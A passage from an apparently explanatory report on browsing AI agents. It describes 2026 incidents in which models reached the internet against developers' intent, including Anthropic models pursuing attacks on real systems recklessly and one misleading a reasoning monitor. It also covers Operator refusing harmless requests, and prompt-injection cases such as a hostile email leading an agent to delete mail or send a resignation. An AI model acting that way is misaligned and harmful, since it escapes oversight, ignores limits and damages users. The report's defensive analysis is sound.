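| Time spent waiting for searches, per episode | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

Without training, accuracy was 27.5 percent. Local training therefore lost no accuracy in these tests, but its 2.8-point lead is too small to conclude that it teaches search better. Live search also slowed training, and extra computers couldn't fix this because search services limit how many requests they accept.

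The quality of the local collection probably matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues started with a set of documents, generated questions from them, and added web pages that an agent would be likely to search for, rather than relying on whatever pages an old archive contained. Searching would be too easy if the collection contained the evidence but no misleading pages.

For ordinary research questions, a team now seems to have little reason to train on the live web. The stored copy is safer, cheaper and faster, and it has not reduced accuracy in tests so far. Live access is easier to justify when a skill depends on the current state of the web, such as following a news story as it changes. Even then, the team can train the model to do most of the searching offline and use live access for a short final test.

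### Unintended access in 2026

By 2026 the models in training were far more capable than WebGPT, and both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which models reached the internet against their developers' intentions.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access while searching for information about a person. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The training job continued for about two and a half hours after the monitoring system raised an alert and staff began to investigate, according to *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on OpenAI's own account.

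That was much slower than the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, after an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the monitoring tools were supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff couldn't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the run.

OpenAI now trains its frontier (most capable) models without live internet access, as it confirmed in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The models practise on stored, indexed pages instead. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

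In OpenAI's "offline" setup, the computers that run and monitor the experiments still need some outside connections, as 林 explains, so OpenAI also has to restrict outgoing traffic and keep the model's environment separate from the machines around it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the July incident showed that isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

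Monitoring can have gaps too. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the system OpenAI was using in July and found that some monitors checked an agent only after it had handed control back to the user. So an agent that kept working could go unchecked for some time. METR hasn't assessed OpenAI's later changes.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

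Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the simulation. After investigating more closely, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped when it recognised that its surroundings were real. But when Anthropic reran that episode from intermediate points, the model continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

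Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also searched about 481 million records of model activity, including records from RL training, and found no other cases as severe. The search could only find cases that its filters and a reviewing model detected, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

Isolation doesn't help when testers deliberately give a model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 was given internet access and took unauthorised actions on live systems.

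The models in Anthropic's incidents had broader tools than WebGPT and were instructed to break into a practice target. OpenAI's case is closer to WebGPT because the model was doing a search task, but that model was much more capable and worked in a different environment. None of these cases shows that it is dangerous to give a model like WebGPT a browser limited to searching and following links.

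The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support Nakano and colleagues' warning that more capable models need stronger proof of safety. At OpenAI, a model gained access that its developers had tried to block. Anthropic's incidents show how much harm can follow when a capable model has access that its developers don't know about.

These cases don't test the prediction about RL. Neither company described a model that changed a web page to improve its own references, earned a higher reward for it and then learned to do it again. Anthropic's four incidents happened during evaluations, so training didn't reinforce the models' actions.

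OpenAI has since proposed something close to Nakano and colleagues' burden of proof. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration. There is good reason to ask for this before release because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, a model in development may not yet have completed its safety training.

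### Before connecting a model in training to the web

1. Start with a stored copy. Use the live web only for a skill the copy can't teach, and write down what that skill is.
2. Allow only the commands the task needs, and enforce the limits in the network as well as in the browser. An instruction saying that there is no internet access isn't a barrier.
3. Try to reach an outside site from inside the environment before the first episode. Require the same test of any partner who builds environments.
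4. Look for ways the model could raise its reward by changing something. If citations count, grade them against copies of the pages saved before the episode began.
5. Add tripwires, and decide in advance which ones will stop the run.
6. Record every outgoing request and check actions while the episode is still running. Don't let the model's explanation settle the matter. In Anthropic's tests, one model's claim that it was in a simulation misled a monitor that read its reasoning.
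7. Name the people who can stop the run, including at night, and time a practice stop.
8. Repeat these checks whenever the model becomes more capable or gets a new tool.

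## Letting the model fill in forms, buy and send

Developers can train a browsing model on a stored copy of the web, but to order groceries for a user, the model has to change something on a real site. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a browser in March 2023, it put off allowing such changes by limiting the browser to GET requests.

### From fetching pages to changing them

A GET request only asks for a page and by convention shouldn't change anything on the site, unlike a POST request, which sends data such as a completed form. A model limited to GET requests therefore normally can't place an order, post a comment or send an email. OpenAI left out form submission because it has "more surface area for security and safety issues".

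The restriction lowers the risk but does not remove it. As in training on the live web, opening a link can still change a record on some sites, and a web address can contain private information.

ChatGPT could already take some actions in 2023 through plugins from companies such as Instacart and OpenTable. Each plugin gave the model a fixed list of commands written by the plugin's developer. Even so, OpenAI's testers found ways to send fraudulent and spam emails through plugins that had no safeguards. A model that uses ordinary websites isn't limited to a fixed list of commands and can press any button on the page.

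### How Operator works

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 to Pro subscribers in the United States. Anthropic had already started a beta programme for a similar product, computer use, in 2024 (Fortune, 2026).

Suppose a user asks Operator to buy unsalted peanuts. The software sends the model a screenshot of the shop's page. The model reasons in writing about the screenshot and what remains to be done, then replies with a click, a scroll or some typing. The software carries out the action and takes another screenshot. This continues until the model finishes or needs the user.

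OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes two stages of training. Supervised learning taught the model to read a screen and click accurately, then RL taught it to reason, correct its errors and adapt to unexpected events. WebGPT's training followed the same order. Operator's training data included public datasets, web crawls and demonstrations in which human trainers solved tasks on a computer. The card doesn't give the number of demonstrations or explain how OpenAI calculated the reward.

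Because Operator worked from screenshots, it had trouble copying long strings, such as Bitcoin wallet addresses. It almost always read the characters off the screen and retyped them instead of copying and pasting. In one test, it had to find a virus's genetic sequence and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never got the letters right. The same kind of error can make a model enter the wrong booking reference in a form, even when it has found the right page.

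### Four safeguards

OpenAI first sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the harm. Operator could buy shoes if the user approved the purchase, since buying the wrong pair is only a nuisance. OpenAI trained it to refuse to trade stocks because that was too risky.

Operator also refused bank transfers and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job applicant. It refused 94 percent of a set of artificially generated tasks of this kind. This caution made it less useful. On OpenAI's standard test of harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones, Operator complied with only 55 percent, compared with 90 percent for GPT-4o.

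For permitted tasks with lasting effects, the model asks for confirmation before the final step. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator drafts an email requesting a password reset, then asks whether to send it. The user can still correct the address or wording then.

Operator hands control to the user to enter passwords and payment details, and to solve the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) says that Operator doesn't collect or take screenshots of anything the user enters while in control. This protects the password but doesn't limit what the model can do once the user has signed in and handed back control. In an email account, for example, the model can read and send email.

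The last safeguard, watch mode, applied to sensitive sites such as email and financial services, where Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page. With ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task once the model had entered a sensitive site. Watch mode ensures that the user is present but not that they are paying attention, and it removes much of the benefit of handing over the task.

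These measures are all designed to guard against the model's own mistakes and to make it harder for a hostile page to take control of the model.

### What went wrong in testing

To measure mistakes, OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were at least partly irreversible or potentially severe:

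- an email sent to the wrong person
- two cases of email labels removed in bulk
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these more serious errors could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 percent. The list also shows that severity depends on more than the type of action. A calendar entry is usually harmless and easy to change, but one with the wrong date for medication could hurt someone before anyone notices.

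OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the model issued 92 percent of the confirmation requests it should have. If the entire 90 percent reduction came from confirmations, users would have to catch about 98 percent of the errors they were shown, which seems optimistic. Users also can't catch an error that the confirmation doesn't show. A user who sees "Shall I save this reminder?" without the date can't tell that the date is wrong.

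Some of an agent's mistakes reveal information, and these can't be undone. In *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, Landymore (2026) reports one man's claim that Meta's Muse agent gave his address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace without his knowledge and sent them to his home. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes manual tests of eight tasks with a high risk of this kind of error. The agent passed all eight, but that is too few to rule out even a fairly common problem.

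### How often the model asks

OpenAI published similar figures for several later systems. In May 2025 it replaced Operator's model with one based on o3 and reran the confirmation test (OpenAI, 2025).

| System | Date | Needed confirmations that appeared | For financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | Not given |
| o3 Operator | May 2025 | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% |
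| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% |

The small differences in the third column probably don't mean much. When OpenAI retested the two earlier systems for the ChatGPT agent card, Operator scored 90.8 percent and o3 Operator 92.1 percent, both lower than before. OpenAI also considers the 91 percent for ChatGPT agent an underestimate, because the test wrongly counted many confirmations as missing. The overall rate has therefore changed little since Operator, while the rate for payments is as high as these tests can measure.

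These figures measure how often the model asked when it should have, but not how often it asked unnecessarily, so a model that requested approval for every click would score 100 percent. In its tests of harmful tasks, OpenAI did report unnecessary refusals, which fell from 30 percent with the original Operator to 13 percent with o3 Operator. But ChatGPT agent correctly refused only 89 percent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, down from 98 percent for o3 Operator.

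OpenAI has also changed how it tells the model when to ask for confirmation. Operator learned the rules in training. By GPT-5.5, OpenAI was training the model to follow a written confirmation policy included in its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that this lets the company update the policy quickly when it finds a problem and lets developers write their own. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* had already offered developers this option. A hospital, for example, could require approval before the model sends any message outside the hospital, while a company testing its own website might require almost no approvals. A careless developer could also choose a policy that is too loose.

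### What the newest tests measure

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI measured how often the model did something the user hadn't authorised, whether or not it should have asked first. It ran the tests in realistic versions of workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales tools. OpenAI made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but there was a safe way to complete each one.

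OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares results with and without the default confirmation policy. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous leading model.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
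| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy prevented about four fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions but only about a third of Astra's. Astra made far fewer of these transactions even without the policy, so the policy had fewer to prevent. The policy made no clear difference to how often Astra sent out private data, perhaps because a model requests approval only when it identifies the data as private.

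These percentages don't predict how often Astra will make an unauthorised purchase in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose tasks that invite mistakes. They are more useful for comparing models, though the size of the improvement depends on which rows and columns are compared. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra's lead over Sol is only two- to threefold in realistic work environments, far smaller than in some of OpenAI's other tests. The overall figures with the policy, 8.0 and 3.0 percent, fall in that range, while without the policy the lead is more than fivefold. Users get the policy by default, so the smaller lead is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to upgrade.

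OpenAI also tested Astra in dots, a product it launched in late September 2026. A dot is an agent that runs continuously on its own cloud computer, with its own browser, and may handle many tasks for the same user. In one test, each dot did an initial task, several related ones, and then a final task. Its permissions often changed along the way without the user saying so. OpenAI found no severe violations, but the share of runs with a moderate one, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, rose from 8.6 percent with five tasks in between to 19.7 percent with ten. It would make sense for a permission to expire when the task that needed it ends.

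### What gets past a confirmation

A confirmation works only if the model asks and the user notices the error. The following calculation uses invented figures, apart from the 92 percent, which is Operator's result. If 5 percent of orders are wrong, the model asks for confirmation on 92 percent of orders, and the user catches 80 percent of the errors shown, the share of all orders that go through with an error is

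0.05 × (1 − 0.92 × 0.80) = 0.0132

or about 1.3 percent. The next table shows what happens when the last two numbers change.

| Confirmations that appear | Errors shown that the user catches | Wrong orders that go through, per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| 92% | 80% | 13 |
| 100% | 80% | 10 |
| 92% | 90% | 9 |
| 100% | 60% | 20 |

Making the model ask every time prevents about three more wrong orders per thousand, as long as the user stays equally attentive. If the extra requests make the user careless enough to catch only 60 percent of errors, more wrong orders go through than before. With a model that always asks, the user has to catch at least 74 percent of errors to match the result in the second row.

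In this example, 95 percent of the confirmations show a correct order, so the user gets used to approving them and will probably read them less carefully. As models improve, that share rises, and people may pay even less attention.

There is little evidence on how people respond to these requests. OpenAI's confirmation tests measure whether the model asks for confirmation, not whether a real user spots the mistake. Some early users found Operator tiring to supervise, according to Futurism. One called it "simply too slow" and complained that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to. A user can get too many requests about routine steps and too few about difficult ones.

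In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith gave an agent a photo of a shopping list and received 72 eggs, although eggs weren't on the list. The agent couldn't explain why it had chosen four cartons of 18. In a screenshot reported by Landymore, it said the eggs were "in the cart you checked out", so Smith appears to have completed the purchase himself without noticing them. One anecdote can't show how common this is, but a final approval doesn't guarantee that the user has read the order.

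Developers can reduce the number of requests by treating questions differently from approvals. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes a reasonable assumption about minor matters but waits before taking a consequential step. According to the AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT, ChatGPT agent similarly needed the user's input to check out a shopping cart but could continue without feedback in some other cases. Deciding which matters are minor is difficult, because a parcel's delivery day may be unimportant to one customer and crucial to another.

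### Alternatives to asking

Narrower permissions work even if nobody notices an error. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement for businesses, companies can restrict the model to approved websites and desktop applications and control uploads and downloads. They can start with a few permissions and add more later. A limit that the browser enforces still works when the model misinterprets its instructions, whereas confirmation depends on the model requesting it. But permission to use a shop's website doesn't prevent the model from buying the wrong peanuts there.

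A prepaid card with $50 on it limits the user's loss to $50, however badly the model behaves. It won't prevent small mistakes, such as an order for 72 eggs, which might well fit within an ordinary grocery budget. If the limit applies to each order, the user also needs a limit on total spending, because the model could make the same small mistake repeatedly.

Making actions reversible could prevent more harm than either of these, because more than half of Operator's errors in testing were easy to undo. A developer can have the model save an email as a draft, move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, or prefer a refundable booking. The user may then need to approve only the steps that can't be reversed. Reversible actions also give the user time to notice an error that wasn't obvious at first.

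Undoing a long series of changes is still hard for models. In difficult coding tests where a model had to remove its own changes and keep the user's, GPT-5.5 succeeded perfectly 52 percent of the time, up from 18 percent for GPT-5.4. These tests used files rather than websites, but the problem would be similar if an agent and its user had both edited the same calendar. The software should record each change so that the model doesn't have to reconstruct it.

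*Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for purchases that go wrong as murky. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for purchases by AI agents, records what each party to a transaction was shown. This record could help settle a dispute about what happened, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) argues that it doesn't help a customer whose agent bought something without approval. Until the rules are clearer, a developer shouldn't count a purchase as reversible just because it might be refundable.

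A second model can also check actions before they happen, which OpenAI calls auto-review. In Codex, the reviewing model examines certain commands, blocks any it considers unsafe and tells the first model not to try something similar. On a computer-use safety test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post, auto-review reduced Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 22.0 to 4.3 percent and Astra's from 2.4 to 1.8 percent. The weaker model improved more, as with the confirmation policy.

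A reviewing model doesn't get tired, but it can be wrong about what the user wanted. When OpenAI adapted auto-review for dots, it edited recorded tasks to make an action unauthorised, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed it. The reviewer did somewhat worse when it was unclear whether the user had given permission, which is also when asking the user is most useful. It is probably sensible to block what is clearly forbidden, let the model do what is easy to reverse, and ask the user only about unclear or irreversible actions.

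### How often tasks succeed

The model can also fail to finish a task, because errors add up quickly over many steps. If a purchase takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, the chance of completing them all without an error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. With 50 steps, it is about 61 percent. To reach 90 percent over 20 steps, the model would need to get each step right about 99.5 percent of the time.

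This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. Models can often recover, for instance by going back after clicking on the wrong product, and Operator's RL was partly meant to teach this. Recovering is harder after the model has sent a message or paid for something.

Operator's original model completed 58.1 percent of WebArena's tasks on self-hosted websites, compared with 78.2 percent for people. It scored 87.0 percent on WebVoyager, a set of mostly simpler tasks on live websites. On OSWorld, which covers work across a whole computer, it scored 38.1 percent, compared with 72.4 percent for people. These figures, which OpenAI published, date from January 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest.

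Models have improved a great deal since then, but the tests have also changed. The following scores are from Astra's launch in September 2026, and each is the best result across reasoning effort levels.

| Test | What the score covers | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer tasks without internet access, with partial credit | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
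| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |
| BrowseComp | Finding facts on the web | 91.5% | 90.4% | 90.8% |

Astra's OSWorld 2.0 score of 72.6 percent includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't the share of tasks Astra completed. Operator's 38.1 percent and the human score come from an older version of the test and can't be compared with it. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, and Sol took about 75. Waiting 40 minutes is acceptable if the user can do something else in the meantime, but not if they have to supervise every step.

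The three models score almost the same on BrowseComp but very differently on AutomationBench, so a buyer who looked only at BrowseComp would learn little about which is better at office work. BrowseComp also doesn't penalize a model for opening useless pages, whereas a wrong click on a checkout page may cost money even if the model later finds the right product.

None of the three tests in the table measures how often a model buys the right item on a live shopping site. A developer who needs that figure will have to test the complete product, including its confirmations, with real users and orders the developer can cancel. The test should separately count correct orders, unfinished orders, errors the user caught and errors that went through.

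## Defending against instructions hidden in web pages

Confirmations and spending limits mainly guard against a model's own mistakes. But a browsing model also reads text that strangers wrote. Some of them will use prompt injection, which means planting false instructions in the text to make the model work for them instead of its user.

### Why a model can mistake a page for its user

Most software keeps commands and data apart. A spreadsheet doesn't delete a file because one of its cells contains the words "delete this file". A language model, however, receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the web page as a single stream of tokens, and all of them influence what it does. Developers can mark where each part begins and ends, but the model has to learn what the marks mean, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

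A model can't ignore every instruction on a web page, because many of them are legitimate. Someone who asks a model to renew a passport wants it to follow the form's directions on how to enter a name and what size of photo to upload, but not an instruction on the same page to send the details elsewhere. The two kinds of instruction may be worded alike, so the model has to judge which serves the user's request.

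Staying on reputable sites isn't enough to protect a browsing agent, because strangers can put instructions in the reviews, comments and advertisements there. Anyone can also send instructions in an email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists attachments, calendar invitations and shared documents as other possible sources.

### Wrong answers, leaked data and unwanted actions

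In its system card for deep research, OpenAI names two harms. An attacker might get the model to give a wrong answer, such as recommending the wrong product, or to reveal something private, such as a secret key that the user included in a question about code.

Models that can act can cause a third kind of harm by doing something the user didn't want. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes an early test in which Claude read a malicious email posing as a security request and deleted the user's emails.

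OpenAI tested deep research against five kinds of attack, all aimed at changing the final answer, for example by adding an advertisement for a website. Without the extra safety training, about 3 percent of 986 text attacks succeeded, as did 11 percent of 161 attacks that involved images. With the training, one of 985 text attacks and one of 181 attacks with images succeeded. None of the five kinds of attack tested whether the model would leak data.

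### What each layer can stop

No single defence deals with all three harms reliably, so developers combine several.

One defense is to train the model to rank its sources of instructions. The developer's rules come first and the user's request second, while text from a page counts only as information. Anthropic does this with reinforcement learning. It puts hidden instructions into simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when they sound official or urgent.

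OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios that had fooled older versions of the model. With no mitigations, the model fell for 62 percent of them. Adding written guidance to its instructions lowered this to 47 percent, and the final model fell for 23 percent, or about seven scenarios. Staff reviewed these and found only one truly concerning. Training can reduce all three harms, but it only makes the model less likely to obey an attacker, who can keep trying new wording.

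A separate monitor can catch some attacks that get past the model. Operator's monitor watched the screen and paused the task if it suspected an attack. It caught 76 of 77 attacks that OpenAI had collected from its testers. After testers found new attacks, OpenAI updated the monitor in a day, raising the share of test attacks it caught from 79 to 99 percent.

Monitors also raise false alarms. Operator's monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that one screen in 10,000 contains an attack. In a million screens, the monitor would catch about 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 3,360 false alarms, so only about 3 percent of its warnings would be real. Users who see mostly false warnings will probably start to dismiss them. Anthropic's extension adjusts Claude's behaviour when its monitors, which Anthropic calls classifiers, detect an attack.

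Limiting which web addresses a model can open can prevent a leak even after an attacker has fooled the model. Deep research can't open an address it has made up, so it can't leak a secret by adding it to the address of an attacker's site. This limit doesn't prevent wrong answers, and it helps less when a model can also fill in forms or send email, since the model could leak the secret that way. Anthropic's extension lets users grant or withdraw access to each site, and at launch Anthropic blocked whole categories of sites, including financial services.

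Browsing while logged out limits what an attacker can reach. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas had a logged-out mode in which ChatGPT acted without the user's account credentials. An attacker who takes over the model in this mode can't read the user's email or spend from a saved card, but the model can still give a wrong answer or leak whatever the user typed into the request. Many of the tasks people want an agent for require logging in, so OpenAI suggests logging in only to the sites a task needs.

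Confirmations can stop an unwanted action, but they are less dependable against an attacker than against an honest mistake, because a model following an attacker's instructions may not ask for confirmation or may make the action sound harmless. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, also cite earlier research showing that people don't reliably notice warnings and that frequent permission requests wear them out. OpenAI also advises users to give narrow instructions, since a request to deal with the whole inbox leaves more room for a hostile email to influence the agent.

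The strictest designs keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. For example, one model could write a plan after seeing only the user's request, while a second model, with no tools, could read the page and return a single value such as a price. Ordinary software would then put the price into the plan. An attacker could falsify the price but couldn't add a step to the plan. WebExplorer's page-reading model doesn't give this protection, because it returns free text, which could include the attacker's instructions.

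However, a fixed plan suits only tasks that are easy to plan in advance, such as checking a price on a known page. In research, the model has to choose its next search based on what it has just read, which it can't do if the design keeps pages from influencing its decisions.

### Measured rates

In August 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. On four other attack types specific to browsers, such as instructions in form fields that people can't see, the safeguards reduced the rate from 35.7 percent to zero. Anthropic ran all these tests in a mode that skips most confirmations, so the rates could be lower for users who approve each important step.

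In November 2025, Anthropic used a stronger test, in which an automated attacker combined techniques known to work and adapted them to the model, with 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

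The safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. With the old safeguards, switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 reduced the attack success rate by about 3 points, while giving Sonnet 4 the new safeguards reduced it by almost 9. Anthropic credits better classifiers and a better way of guiding the model once the classifiers detect an attack. It still considers a 1 percent success rate a meaningful risk.

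By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting much better results for Claude Opus 5, whose system card lists prompt injection among the areas with the largest safety gains over Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

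OpenAI added results to GPT-5.6's system card in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05 percent of the time when an automated attacker sent text directly through the chat. Attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they reach a browsing model, succeeded 3.77 percent of the time. Both companies have released newer models since then.

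### Why the rates can't be ranked

| System | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 31 scenarios that had fooled older versions | 62% before mitigation, 23% after |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Nearly 1,000 text attacks on the final answer | 3.0% before, 0.1% after |
| Claude in Chrome, August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% before, 11.2% after |
| Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% before, 1.4% after |
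| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, success within 200 attempts | 78.6% before, 57.1% after |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Attacks through tools and outside content | 3.77% |

OpenAI chose Operator's test scenarios because they had worked on earlier versions, which raises the rate. The attacks on deep research were simpler, and OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced. The table therefore doesn't show that Operator was several times easier to fool than deep research. It also doesn't show that Anthropic's models got much worse between November and February.

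The success of an attack also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. With a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. A company that quoted only the coding result would give a very misleading impression of the model.

The tests also count success differently. In Anthropic's November test, the rate is the share of individual attacks that worked. The Opus 4.6 figure is the chance that at least one of 200 attempts worked, which will be much higher than the per-attack rate for the same model. A comparison is fair only if the attacks, number of attempts, tools and safeguards all match, as they do across the rows of Anthropic's November table.

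### What happens when attackers try again

A low success rate per attempt offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634

or about 63 percent. Reducing the rate to 0.1 percent per attempt would lower this to about 10 percent.

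Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that resists one attack will probably resist others like it. In Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, very strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
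| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The independence formula is close at ten attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's success at 100. The measured 63 percent matches the earlier calculation only by coincidence. The attacker still succeeds more often than not, so the general warning applies.

An attacker who doesn't care which user falls victim has an easier task. If 10,000 people's agents read the same hostile page, and each has a 1 percent chance of following its instructions, the attack will affect an average of 100 people, even if the agents' failures are correlated. A developer therefore has to consider how many users an attack can reach as well as how often it works on one of them.

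### OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas

Attackers adapt, so a fixed set of tests soon goes out of date. In December 2025, OpenAI described using RL to train a language model to attack the agent in Atlas, a browser it has since discontinued.

The attacker sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which predicts how the Atlas agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. Outside attackers have less to learn from because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning.

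OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because a serious attack may need the agent to take dozens or hundreds of steps, and the attacker finds out only at the end whether it worked. In one example, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

When the attacker found a new type of attack, OpenAI trained the agent against it, focusing on the attacks that still worked. OpenAI also used the records to improve its monitors and the agent's written safety instructions. By the time of the announcement, it had released a retrained agent to all Atlas users.

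The method has the same weakness as optimising against a single reward model. The agent may learn to resist the kinds of attack that one attacker tends to use and remain vulnerable to others. OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. But Anthropic found that human researchers were consistently better than automated systems at finding creative attacks, so relying on only one of the two would be unwise. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the retraining, so it is impossible to say how much safer Atlas became.

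### The University of Washington study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, assumed that some injections would succeed and examined what the browser would then allow.

Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's content. The policy dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. It also separates a page from anything embedded in it, such as an advertisement. It lets someone keep an unsafe site open in one tab and their bank in another. An agent that reads both sites and can type into either one could carry information between them despite the policy.

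The researchers built test websites and tried seven products by hand in late January and early February 2026. They presented the paper at a workshop that April.

| Product | Read embedded content from another site | Typed into a page when the user asked |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords |
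| Brave Leo | No | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |

In the first four products, the barrier between sites was only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed a theft of test data only on Atlas, where a page took content from a site embedded in it and an embedded site took content from the page around it. On the other three, they showed that the conditions for an attack existed. They didn't find an injection that worked, but they weren't trying to develop sophisticated ones.

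They also asked each agent to follow any instructions on a page. Atlas complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. This test is weaker evidence about injection because the user had asked the agent to follow the page's instructions.

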